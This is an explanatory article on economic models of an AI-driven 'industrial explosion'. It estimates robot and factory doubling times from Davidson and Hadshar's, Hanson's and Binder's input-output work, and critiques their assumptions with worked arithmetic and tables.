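# Industrial-explosion models: how fast AI-directed robot production could grow, and what the growth curves assume

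## What industrial-explosion models describe

An industrial explosion is a period in which automated industry builds more automated industry, so that physical output grows many times faster than it does today. Industry here means the whole supply chain for manufactured goods, including mines, power stations, steelworks, chip plants, machine tools, and the robots that would work in all of them. The term is recent. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) defined it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* as "a rapid and sustained increase in the rate of society's industrial expansion", and expected it to follow once AI systems had sped up research.

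An industrial-explosion model estimates how fast output could grow during such a period if people no longer had to do the work. The modeller calculates this from figures they can look up or estimate today, such as what a factory costs, how much it produces in a year, and how long it takes to build.

### Why industry does not multiply itself today

Machines already make machines, and robot arms help to build other robots, but production still depends on human labour. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that however cheap tools become, "you cannot manufacture new workers".

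Suppose a country doubled its stock of factories while its workforce stayed the same. Each factory would have half the staff, and the owners of the new ones would earn little from them. The researcher Carl Shulman explained in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* that each additional machine is worth less when there are fewer workers per factory and per tool. The world's population grows by only about 1% a year, so a rich economy has little reason to add machinery much faster than it already does. Binder estimates that people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment.

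Industrial-explosion models describe an economy in which robots do the manual work and AI systems direct them, so factories can produce their own workers. Factories make robots, which build and staff more factories. As long as the owners reinvest the output in construction, the total stock of robots and factories compounds. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect a large array of machines, many of them not humanoid, that make parts for one another and can reproduce the whole array only by working together. They warn against picturing a single humanoid robot that assembles a copy of itself.

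This loop needs no new inventions. Economists usually hold that a country already using the best technology can grow only as fast as new ideas arrive, but Binder points out that this assumes a workforce that can't be enlarged at will. Once machines that do the workers' jobs can be copied too, copying existing factories is enough. The loop does require full automation, meaning that machines do every physical and cognitive task in production. If even one task can be done only by people, the old limit on growth returns, though at a higher level of output.

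### Growth rates and doubling times

For steady growth, one formula converts a growth rate into a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double:

doubling time = 0.693 / continuous annual growth rate

Doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the continuous growth rate. One of the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of a technical series by Binder, is about 0.8 a year, which gives a doubling time of 0.87 years, or roughly ten months. Because growth compounds within the year, an economy growing at this rate ends the year 2.2 times as large as it began, compared with 1.8 times under simple addition. At an ordinary economy's growth rate of about 4%, the difference is negligible.

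A doubling time also means little without knowing what is doubling. The number of robots can double several times while total output barely grows, because there are so few robots at first. Davidson and Hadshar give this caveat for the early years of their own scenario.

If output doubles every year, ten doublings take ten years and multiply output about a thousandfold. This is exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant. If instead the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes four-fifths as long as the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years. The series 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... adds up to five, so infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. That is physically impossible, so a modeller who assumes that doubling times shorten has to say where the shortening stops.

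According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), growth in self-copying industry would speed up if doubling the inputs more than doubled the output. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots in the same time, which by itself gives steady exponential growth. Growth accelerates if robots also become easier to make, and slows if ores become harder to extract faster than engineers can compensate. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 80% for automated chip production and about 50% for AI software alone. It calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict.

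### Where the models came from

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, took a textbook growth model in 2001 and let computers fill human jobs. Steady growth in that model follows from a short formula:

growth rate = (technology growth + labour share × population growth + computer share × rate at which computer prices fall) / (1 − other-capital share − computer share)

Hanson set technology growth at 1% a year and population growth at 1.5%, and let computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. With a labour share of 0.25, a computer share of 0.02 and 0.5 for all other capital, world output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every sixteen years. Once computers can do any human job, labour's 0.25 is added to the computer share. Output then grows by 45% a year and doubles every eighteen months. Growth rises because fast-falling computer prices replace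 slow population growth in the numerator of the growth formula, and the denominator shrinks from 0.48 to 0.23.

The result depends heavily on computers continuing to get cheaper at the same pace. Hanson also assumed that capital never wears out and that all new capital comes into use immediately, so factories in the model take no time to build. In a variant where technology improves with experience, a small change in labour's share, from 0.25 to 0.24, eliminated the steady-growth solution and left only continual acceleration. Hanson cited his earlier projection from historical trends, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the switch to doubling times of one to two years. The switch had not happened by the end of that year.

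In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson used long-run history to examine whether the world economy could grow by 30% a year, doubling every two to three years. One method he assessed was a model by David Roodman that was fitted to 12,000 years of data and in which growth keeps accelerating.

Unlike the work above, Carl Shulman's 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, describes production inside factories. In his scenario, AI systems have abundant intelligence but very few robots, so at first they direct human workers through phones and headsets. Car plants switch to making robots, much as American industry switched to making weapons in the Second World War. Growth then depends on how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment takes to produce its own equivalent. Shulman thought the robot population could double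 in less than a year, and later in months. He distinguished this physical copying time from the time a robot takes to earn back its price, which can be far shorter.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), Todd used weight to estimate how many robots the world's car factories could make if they were converted. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing some 1.5 tonnes each. If each robot weighs 80 kilograms and half the capacity is lost in conversion, those factories could make nearly a billion robots a year. Todd thought this was possible in perhaps under five years. Weight is a crude measure for something as intricate as a robot, and Todd asked readers who knew manufacturing for better information.

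Davidson and Hadshar combined the pieces into a single account that May, in what they call a rough research note. In April 2026, Denain and Rivière (2026) of the research group Epoch AI published *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, which mostly sets aside robots that build robots. They assumed that ordinary engineers and workers run the plants, and examined how far factories and parts supplies would let production grow from the roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025. Binder's 2026 series covered the whole economy, not just robot plants, using official accounts of what each American industry buys from every other.

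These estimates are less independent than they may appear. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting one of their two methods for estimating the first doubling time. Binder builds on earlier work by Arnscheidt and thanks Davidson for comments. When several of these authors arrive at a doubling time of about a year, their agreement is some evidence for that figure, but weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

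### Three stages and an axis without dates

The headline chart in Davidson and Hadshar's note shows three stages in succession, with ever steeper curves. The horizontal axis carries one word, "Time".

In the first stage, AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work while AI systems tell them how. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that a system can advise them in real time and use the same data to help reorganise whole factories. By a rough estimate, this could raise output about tenfold, but the gain comes only once because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. In the second stage, autonomous robot factories, machines take over the physical work, including building more robots. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines can build a very wide range of structures. Small things copy themselves faster, as bacteria do compared with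 animals, partly because they have more surface area for their mass and so can take in material more quickly.

The text describes more gradual transitions than the chart suggests, with robots displacing people task by task. Davidson and Hadshar measure the first stage by the productivity of physical work and the second by the number of robots, so a single output curve would have to join two quantities that grow at different rates.

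Some readers doubt that the middle stage would happen. In comments on the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion*, they asked why a vastly superhuman AI would bother with clumsy large robots if it could develop nanotechnology in a laboratory. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this possibility and say growth would then be faster. But the commenter who suggested that one laboratory and a few days would be enough said only that he suspects this.

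A curve with no scale along the bottom fits an explosion that lasts three years as well as one that lasts sixty. Dating it takes five numbers:

- The starting level, meaning how much automated capacity exists when the loop closes. Growth from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about seventeen doublings. From ten million a year it takes fewer than seven.
- The first doubling time. In the example above, where each doubling takes four-fifths as long as the last, a first doubling of three years instead of one would stretch ten doublings from four and a half years to more than thirteen.
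- The reinvestment share, the fraction of output that goes into building more capacity. Binder's automated economy doubles its output roughly every year if it reinvests everything, and every twenty months if it reinvests half.
- The rate of learning, or how much easier production becomes as output accumulates. If robots become twice as easy to make, Davidson and Hadshar reason, their number grows at twice the rate.
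- The floor, the shortest doubling time that construction, energy or physics allows. A floor of three months would barely affect the first ten doublings in the example, but thirty doublings would take nearly ten years instead of five.

Davidson and Hadshar discuss most of these in their text and give figures for several, but the chart does not combine them into a timetable. One commenter asked the pair for more quantitative estimates.

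### Why physical growth would start later and run slower

The note places the whole process after the start of an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in AI's cognitive abilities that AI systems themselves drive. Davidson and Hadshar expect cognitive work to be easier to automate than physical work, for three reasons. The tasks that matter most for AI research are less varied than physical tasks. Documents and meeting notes record how people do these research tasks, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. The research tasks are also done entirely on computers, which avoids the frictions of the physical world.

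Their case for a slower pace has two parts, and the first is weaker. AI chips double their computing power per dollar about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less. Robot technology doubles in efficiency perhaps every one to four years, but that range comes from a bank's figures on robot costs and includes the two-year figure for chips.

The second part concerns delay, which is harder to escape. Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run millions of copies almost immediately, but even with a perfect design for a humanoid robot, building millions of them would take years. According to Forethought, training a leading AI system takes about three months, while building a new chip plant takes years. Shulman drew the same contrast in 2023, noting that better software can improve every chip already in use, while a better chip design helps only the chips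 made afterwards. AI might shorten the construction delay, and robots working around the clock might shorten it further, but construction would still take time.

The order may be less clear-cut in practice. Another commenter on LessWrong pointed out that companies might deploy general-purpose robots in large numbers before any intelligence explosion, in which case much of the hardware would already be in place when the software improved.

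### Conditional forecasts

All of these results are conditional. Denain and Rivière assume a large advance in robotics. Binder asks what would happen to the economy if AI could do the cognitive work that people do, and concedes that nobody knows whether that will happen in 2030 or 2050. Davidson and Hadshar say that people might choose to halt the expansion at any stage.

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats this as an implicit prediction that full automation will not happen, which "is a claim about technology rather than economics". This is a fair challenge to anyone who grants full automation and still forecasts slow growth, but it does not show that full automation is coming. Binder discussed the series on a podcast published as *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026). The person who reposted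 the episode on another forum made the same point, writing that the analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". With all five numbers, the axis could show years since automation began, but converting those to calendar years would take a separate forecast of AI and robotics.

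## One-time gains from AI directing human workers

Davidson and Hadshar get their tenfold estimate for AI-directed human labour by multiplying three gains: each worker produces twice as much, better-run firms produce three times as much, and twice as many people work in manual jobs. The product is twelve, which they round to ten, and they say they are uncertain about the size of each gain.

The figure helps set the starting level for the robot stage. If AI direction raised output only two and a half times, that stage could start two doublings lower.

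### Where the three factors come from

The factor of two for better workers rests partly on wages. American labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour, so the best paid earn twice as much as the worst paid, but less than twice the average. Studies of people doing the same job at the same firm are better evidence. In one study of mostly manual jobs, the standard deviation of output, a measure of how much workers vary, was about a fifth of the average. Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI could bring everyone to three standard deviations above the average, which is 1.6 times average output if output follows a bell curve. A similar study gives 1.9 times.

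Three standard deviations above average is a demanding target, since only about one worker in 740 is that good. The size of the spread is less uncertain. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) found that, outside sales, the standard deviation was about 19% of average output in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in highly complex ones. Workers three standard deviations above average would then produce 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 times the average. The gap is widest in jobs that demand the most thinking, where spoken advice from an AI system should also help most. In simple jobs, more of the difference may come from strength, dexterity and effort, which a headset can't supply.

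Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain from better-run firms using three papers on how much productivity varies between firms. They assume an improvement of two standard deviations, which gives a gain of 1.7 to 3.7 times depending on the paper, and they settle on about three. They don't assume a larger improvement because AI could quickly improve a firm's planning but, without advanced robots, could do much less to improve the quality of its equipment.

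No study is cited for the doubling of the manual workforce. The reasoning is that AI would take over office work and the people who used to do it would move into manual jobs. For the workforce to double, about as many people would have to move as already do manual work, and all of them would have to be willing and physically able.

### Whether the gains multiply

Multiplying the factors assumes that each gain is still fully available after the others have happened. The worker figure comes from comparisons inside single firms, so differences between firms can't explain it, which supports multiplying. But some firms are more productive partly because they employ better workers. Once AI has brought all firms' staff up to the same standard, part of that productivity gap will have closed, so better organisation will add less than a threefold gain. Former office workers are a further complication,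 because they would first have to catch up with the average manual worker.

Machines are a larger problem. Economists often describe production with the Cobb-Douglas function:

output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is how productively a firm uses both. The exponent on K is the capital share, the part of income that goes to the owners of capital, set here at a common textbook value of 1/3. If AI direction multiplies effective labour by twelve while the machines stay the same, output rises by a factor of 12^(2/3), or about 5.2. If the capital share is a half, as it may be in heavy industry, output rises by a factor of only about 3.5.

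Output rises more if good management also gets more out of the machines. The threefold gain from better-run firms then goes into A, only the fourfold gain from better and more numerous workers goes into L, and output rises 7.6-fold.

Cobb-Douglas also makes it fairly easy to substitute labour for machines. A stricter version sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.5 instead of 1. With today's quantities all set to one, output is 1 / ((1/3)/K + (2/3)/L). If the machines stay fixed, even unlimited labour could at most triple output.

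| What AI direction changes | Cobb-Douglas | Harder substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Labour only, twelvefold | 5.2× | 2.6× |
| Labour fourfold, and firms get three times as much from both labour and machines | 7.6× | 6.0× |
| Labour twelvefold, and the stock of machines grows twelvefold too | 12× | 12× |

Only the last row reaches ten, and it requires years of construction. Fixed machinery limits output somewhat less than the example suggests, because many factories stand idle at night and could run more shifts with extra workers. Blast furnaces and chip plants would gain little from extra workers on more shifts, because they already run around the clock.

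Assembly plants would also need more materials and energy to raise their output. Building ten times as many cars the same way takes ten times as much steel. AI could direct workers in steelworks, mines and power stations too, but those industries use a lot of equipment per worker, so better labour alone would raise their output least. Supplies of materials and energy would therefore probably limit how much the assembly plants could produce.

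### How much of the gap between plants AI could close

Binder, in the third part of the technical series, is much more cautious about better management, one of several speed-ups considered there. Binder starts from US Bureau of Labor Statistics data, in which a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity in a typical manufacturing industry produces roughly 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder assumes that AI could close only about a third of this gap. With the slightly smaller gap given in that part's appendix, about 42%, the gain is about 12%. Binder assumes a 10% gain for other industries.

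The one-third figure comes from *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (2019), for which Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to survey 35,000 manufacturing plants in 2010 and again in 2015. Management practices accounted for more than 20% of the variation in productivity, and for about a third when combined with research, workers' education and spending on information technology. Binder attributes the rest to sources of variation that AI could not eliminate, such as pricing, location and errors in the data.

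The survey's details make a threefold gain look even less likely. Bloom and colleagues scored each plant between 0 and 1 on 16 questions about how structured its management was. Plants one standard deviation above the average score produced 26% more per employee. Among plants in the same industry with similar machinery, materials, size and staff education, the difference was less than 4%. About half the variation in the scores was measurement error, so the true effect might be twice as large, but even 8% would be a small gain. However, 40% of the variation in management was between plants of the same firm. Many companies could apparently improve just by copying their own best plants, and AI seems suited to helping them do it.

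Binder also sets a lower target than Davidson and Hadshar. Binder uses the 90th percentile, which is about 1.3 standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve, while Davidson and Hadshar go up to two. On the Bureau's figures, two standard deviations would mean about 1.9 times the typical plant's productivity, which is near the bottom of Davidson and Hadshar's range of 1.7 to 3.7. Most of the remaining disagreement is over how much of the productivity gap reflects management, and Binder has better evidence on that. But we can't infer much from a survey of existing factories about one that AI has redesigned from scratch.

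Lower figures throughout give a much lower total. If workers are 1.6 times as productive and twice as numerous, better management adds 12%, and the stock of machines stays fixed, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives about 2.4 times today's output.

### Whether the best workers are far better than the rest

David Manheim objected on Twitter that Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion depended entirely on assuming that worker quality follows a bell curve. If extreme performers are much more common than a bell curve allows (a fat-tailed distribution), the best workers could be many times better than average, and matching them would bring a much larger gain.

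Manheim accepted that the number of items a manual worker makes varies only within a limited range. But such counts leave out consistency, quality and the ability to scale up. Small differences in care can matter a great deal when a product takes many steps. If a machine has 100 parts and a worker fits each one correctly 99% of the time, only 37% of the machines have no faults. At 99.9%, the figure is 90%.

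Davidson replied that manual workers already in the top 10% probably don't have room for massive improvements in consistency and quality. Davidson also doubted that today's unproductive workers could reach the top 0.1%, even with ideal coaching, which concedes a weakness in the original estimate. Davidson added that the spread could be much bigger if AI were free to redesign factories. When asked for evidence of fat tails among manual workers, Manheim had none and thought the numbers firms collect would not show them.

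There is some relevant data, most of it old. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley tested 229 samples of individual output in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017). About three-quarters had an exponential tail, which is heavier than a bell curve's but much lighter than the most extreme kinds. Most of these samples covered researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The few manual samples date from 1940 to 1965 and give mixed results:

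- A sample of 40 electrical-fixture assemblers fitted a bell curve.
- Workers in a casting shop had an exponential tail, as did one of two groups of lampshade sewers.
- For 35 wirers, a group of pelt pullers and the other lampshade sewers, the test could not settle on a shape.

Other figures suggest that three standard deviations on a bell curve may understate how productive the best workers are. According to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), the top 1% of people in many regular jobs, a category broader than manual work, produce 3–4% of all output, which makes them three to four times as productive as the average. In their appendix, Davidson and Hadshar cite a study that measured performance in dollars. The distribution in that study was far from a bell curve. One standard deviation meant twice the median worker's productivity, two meant seven times and three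 meant 25 times.

Manheim may therefore be right about the spread. But a wider spread raises the tenfold estimate only if AI can pass on whatever makes the best workers so good. 80,000 Hours warns that heavy tails can come from luck, which coaching can't pass on.

### Evidence from workplaces

There is little recent field evidence on AI systems that guide manual workers in real time. Plumbers are among the few manual workers for whom reports exist, and those reports are anecdotal. SlashGear's *Even Plumbers Utilize ChatGPT To Perform Their Duties* describes plumbers who upload a photo of a leaking joint and get back diagnostic steps or compatible parts, although the firm it covers benefited most in paperwork. Similarly, in a survey by the software company Housecall Pro, more than 70% of home-service professionals used AI to reduce administrative work, not for jobs in the field (Plumbing &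 Mechanical, *70%+ of home service professionals now use AI to cut admin work*, 2025).

Controlled trials have not filled the gap. When Brosch and colleagues (2025) registered *New Technologies and Productivity*, a trial with 800 German apprentices, they wrote that little was known about how generative AI affects middle-skilled workers. The apprentices are IT specialists and digital clerks who do all the tasks on a computer, so even good results would reveal little about welders or bricklayers.

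There is more data from factories, but it covers a different use of AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied US manufacturers in 2017 and 2021 and found that productivity fell significantly when they adopted industrial AI and rose only later. Unfinished goods accumulated, and the firms bought robots and cut staff. Early adopters that got through this period grew faster on average. The data predate today's AI systems, and these firms were replacing workers as well as helping them. Even so, the study suggests that productivity could fall before the one-time gain arrives.

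AI's effect on productivity across the whole economy is still small. American labour productivity has risen well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, but *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) traces most of the gains to a few industries. Productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, but AI adoption explained little of the overall shift. In the baseline model of *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), AI raises productivity and saves inputs. None of these studies measures how much more a manual worker produces when an AI system gives the instructions, so the factor of two is still based on differences between people who work without one.

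### What a one-time gain does to the growth curve

A one-time tenfold rise in output equals 3.3 doublings. If it took three years, output would double about every eleven months, close to the pace Binder expects from an automated economy. Growth would then fall back towards its old rate, from a higher level of output, because people would be working about as efficiently as they can. Anyone looking only at those three years could mistake the rise for the start of an industrial explosion.

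How much time this saves depends on how fast robot-run industry grows afterward. A head start of 3.3 doublings saves 3.3 years if that industry doubles every year, but only about ten months if it doubles every three months.

Some of the head start may also disappear when robots replace the workers, because it will no longer matter how productive those workers had become. Only the factories, mines and power stations that people built with the extra output would remain. If the extra output went to consumer goods instead, the robots would begin with little more industry than exists today.

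Getting more output from each machine has a lasting effect on growth. Suppose every $1 billion of machinery in an automated economy produces $700 million of new machinery a year. If everything is reinvested and there is no wear or construction delay, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year and doubles about once a year. If better management gets 10% more out of the same machinery, the rate rises to 0.77 and the doubling time falls to 0.9 years. After ten years, the economy has twice as much machinery as it would have had otherwise, whereas a 10% rise in output that didn't change the growth rate would leave it only 10% ahead.

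This is why Binder divides the gain from better management into two parts. Binder assumes that half of it saves only labour, which is already cheap in an automated economy, so this half hardly affects growth. The other half, about 6% in manufacturing, also saves machinery and materials and produces most of the speed-up. Binder admits that the evidence for an even split is indirect.

Davidson and Hadshar also let better management affect the growth rate. They suggest that AI control of factories and robots could shorten the first robot doubling time by a factor of two to four. They considered the full sixfold gain from better workers and better-run firms, but thought it too aggressive because new factories are hard to build quickly. The same improvement can raise both the level of output and its growth rate if it increases the output of each machine. With Binder's figures, better management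 alone would shorten the doubling time by only a few per cent.

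## How fast automated industry could copy itself

Davidson and Hadshar made two estimates of how long automated industry would take to copy itself, each from a few prices. Binder calculated the time from the US government's accounts of nearly 400 industries. All the estimates are close to a year, but each could change a lot under different assumptions.

### What factories and robots earn compared with what they cost

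A factory's value added is its sales revenue minus what it spends on materials, parts and energy. If a $1 billion factory adds $1 billion of value a year, and all that value takes the form of new factories, it pays for a copy of itself in a year. If it adds half as much value, a copy takes two years. Davidson and Hadshar apply this to all of American manufacturing, which in 2022 added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a copying time of 2.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar print both dollar figures as billions, but they must mean trillions, since *The AI Industrial Explosion* counts about $27 trillion of private equipment and structures across the US economy.

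That division assumes the copy sits idle until it is finished. If each new machine starts work immediately, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and doubles in 1.4 years. If a tenth of the equipment also wears out each year, the rate falls to 0.38 and the doubling time rises to 1.8 years, so "about two years" is a fair reading of the data.

Davidson and Hadshar point out that this may be too fast, because complex factories often take more than a year to build. The calculation also treats workers as free, although labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing equipment. They think running factories day and night would more than make up for the labour cost. Their two- to fourfold speed-up from AI management then brings the doubling time down to a year or less. The drop from two years to one therefore depends entirely on that speed-up, which is far larger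 than Binder's evidence supports.

For their second estimate, Davidson and Hadshar imagine humanoid robots that cost the same as today's but can do any manual job. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot can work three times the hours, and they assume it does twice as much per hour as the average worker, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots cost $30,000 to $150,000 to make. At $100,000, a robot pays for itself in five months.

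They give two reasons why robots could not double that fast. The first is that someone has to build the extra factories. A robot's price today includes only a small part of its factory's cost, because the owner expects to recover that cost over perhaps ten years. For the number of robots to double every two years, the owner has to recover it in two, so the factory's share of the price rises fivefold. In two years a robot earns 4.8 times its original price, so costs and earnings roughly balance.

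The two-year figure holds only if the cost of the factory makes up the robot's whole price. If it makes up a fifth, the same arithmetic gives about 13 months. But most of the remaining price goes to motors, chips and metal, and part of that money pays for other factories. The right share therefore depends on the whole supply chain, which this method can't trace.

The second reason is that building factories so quickly would be very expensive. A new factory now takes one to two years to build, and doubling in five months would mean building one in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think both problems become minor at a doubling time of around two years, so they estimate a range of one to two years. If half the cost of making a robot is human office work that AI could do almost for free, the doubling time halves again, to "about 1 year or less". They put less weight on this method than on the first.

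The paper's final figure for the initial doubling time is inconsistent. The main text puts it on the order of a year. The appendix lists reasons to expect the shorter end of the range, such as help from human workers and existing factories, but concludes that the first doublings will probably take "a few years". A later estimate of how fast robots might eventually double starts from one year.

### Following the supply chain

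A factory can't build a copy of itself on its own. It needs steel from a mill, the mill needs ore, electricity and rolling machinery, and the makers of that machinery need steel. Input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other, record these links. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But forecasting an ordinary economy five years ahead is much easier than describing one that doubles every year.

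The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it produced. This maximum self-reproduction rate is also called the von Neumann growth rate.

The calculation is easiest to follow with a single industry. Suppose that producing $1 of output a year uses up $0.50 of the industry's own output as materials and parts. It also takes $0.80 of equipment and buildings, a tenth of which wears out each year, so replacements cost another $0.08. That leaves $0.42 for new capacity. Each extra dollar of yearly output needs $0.80 of capacity, so:

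growth rate = 0.42 / 0.80 = 0.525 a year

Output doubles in 0.693 / 0.525, or 1.3 years. Davidson and Hadshar's first method gives the same result when wear is subtracted, because value added is $0.50 and 0.50/0.80 − 0.10 is also 0.525.

Suppose two industries depend on each other, one producing materials and the other producing machines. Both need machines to operate, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year.

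| To produce $1 a year of | Materials used up | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| Machines | $0.40 | $1.00 |

To make $100 of machines a year, this economy needs $50 of materials, of which $40 goes into the machines and $10 into producing the materials themselves. It also needs $200 of machines in place, half in each industry. Each year $20 of those wear out, so making $100 of new machines adds a net $80 to the stock. The stock therefore grows at a rate of 80/200, or 0.4 a year, and both industries can keep expanding at that rate, doubling every 1.7 years.

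No other arrangement allows faster growth. Growth of 0.45 a year would take $90 of additional machines and $20 of replacements, but the economy makes only $100. Changing the mix doesn't help either, because the machine makers run short with less than $50 of materials, and anything above $50 piles up unused, wasting the work of the machines that produced it. Slower growth is possible and leaves something for people to consume. The economy's limit is therefore the largest growth rate at which supply still covers every need.

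Measured separately, the materials industry earns 30% a year on its machines and the machine industry earns 50%. The whole economy grows 40% a year because neither industry can expand without the other, so an estimate based only on machine factories would be too high.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* extends this balance to hundreds of industries. In matrix form it is:

(I − A − D) x = g K x

- x is a list of how much each industry produces in a year, and g is the growth rate they all share.
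- A holds the purchases, such as the dollars of steel that go into each dollar of cars.
- D holds the yearly replacement of worn-out equipment and buildings.
- K holds the equipment and buildings that each dollar of yearly output requires.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged and so stands for total output.

The left side is what remains after industries have used up their inputs and replaced what wore out. The right side is the new equipment they need to grow at rate g. Binder sets household consumption and foreign trade to zero.

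With hundreds of industries, many values of g can solve the equation, but by the Perron-Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices, only one gives every industry positive output. That value is also the fastest growth rate that any mix of industries could sustain.

### From official accounts to growth rates

Binder takes A from the 2017 tables, the most recent detailed set, and keeps 398 industries. K comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's accounts of the equipment and structures each industry holds, in about 60 categories such as trucks, metalworking machinery and warehouses. Binder matches each category to the industry that makes it. The private accounts leave out roads, water systems and public power utilities, so Binder adds about $7 trillion for these, bringing the total to $34 trillion. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and structures 2–4%.

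A doesn't include wages, so the model so far treats labour as free. To put a price on labour, Binder adds an industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres. A robot body costs $30,000, works almost around the clock and replaces about four full-time workers, who would together earn $280,000 a year. Replacing each dollar of yearly wages for physical work therefore takes roughly 10 cents' worth of robot.

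Computing adds about 5 cents per dollar of wages for both office and manual workers, because data centres also run the AI that controls the robots. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, and performs about 30 quadrillion calculations a second. Binder relies on a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that one quadrillion calculations a second is plausibly enough to match a human brain. People work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a server running all year can do the work of about 130 people.

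The results also depend on how heavily plants use their machines. A plant that produces twice as much with the same equipment needs half as much equipment per dollar of output. Binder uses a Census Bureau survey in which manufacturers estimate how much they could produce at full capacity within their usual shifts, and how much they could produce in a national emergency, running day and night except for maintenance and other unavoidable downtime. Growth rates are per year, with doubling times in brackets.

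| Machine use | Free labour | Robots and computing at central cost | Robots and computing at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full capacity, usual shifts | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (0.81 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

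Binder expects a robot economy to operate between the last two rows. Official depreciation rates depend only on a machine's age, but harder use could wear machines out faster. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency use and 9 points lower at continuous use. These reductions are small compared with the differences between rows.

With free labour and current machine use, Binder's growth rate is 0.61 a year. Davidson and Hadshar's manufacturing data imply only 0.38 after allowing for wear, even though Binder counts every supplier. A likely reason is that the fastest-growing economy consists largely of construction and machine building, which need relatively little equipment for their output. The manufacturing average also includes oil refineries and chemical plants, which need a lot.

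### How much robots and computing matter

At Binder's central cost estimates, robots and data centres make up about 2% of output in the fastest-growing economy. A $30,000 robot that does $30-an-hour work around the clock pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy takes about a year to double. The robots are useless without factories, power stations and mines, which take far more of the economy's output to copy.

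Binder's own results show that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would slow growth substantially, although Binder claims in an August 2026 essay that it would have no significant effect. At current machine use, growth falls by two-fifths, from 0.56 to 0.33 a year, and the economy takes just over two years to double instead of fifteen months. That is still very fast by today's standards, but ten doublings would take about twenty-one years instead of twelve.

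Computing could also cost much more than ten times the central figure. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computing power covers four orders of magnitude, so if it is centred on the figure Binder uses, the top of the range is a hundred times higher. Suppose that in the one-industry example, labour used to cost 30 cents of each dollar of output. Replacing it takes 1.5 cents' worth of data centre at Binder's central cost, which hardly matters. At a hundred times that cost, it takes $1.50, nearly double the $0.80 of all other equipment, and the doubling time rises from 1.3 years to almost six. Even that is optimistic, because AI chips lose value faster than the 10% a year used in the example.

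Replying to a reader as djbinder, Binder accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, but didn't expect this to last, because AI keeps getting cheaper to run. The growth rates in the table therefore apply once AI can do people's work cheaply, which may be some years after it can first do the work.

### Other countries

To check whether American industry is unusually good at reproducing itself, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 17 other rich countries, using coarser data that covered 45 industries instead of 398. The rates for Ireland and the United Kingdom, 1.14 and 0.92 a year, were much higher than the rest, but Binder set both aside because of problems in the data. In Ireland, multinational companies report profits from production elsewhere, which makes the country's equipment look more productive than it is.

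The other countries' growth rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany (doubling in 1.8 years) to 0.68 in France (doubling in 1.0 years). The United States matches the average of 0.54. Its rate in the detailed tables is 0.61, so the coarse data probably slightly understate every country's growth rate. China, the world's largest manufacturer, is missing because Binder couldn't find reliable data. Binder expects somewhat faster growth there because Chinese production uses more labour and less equipment.

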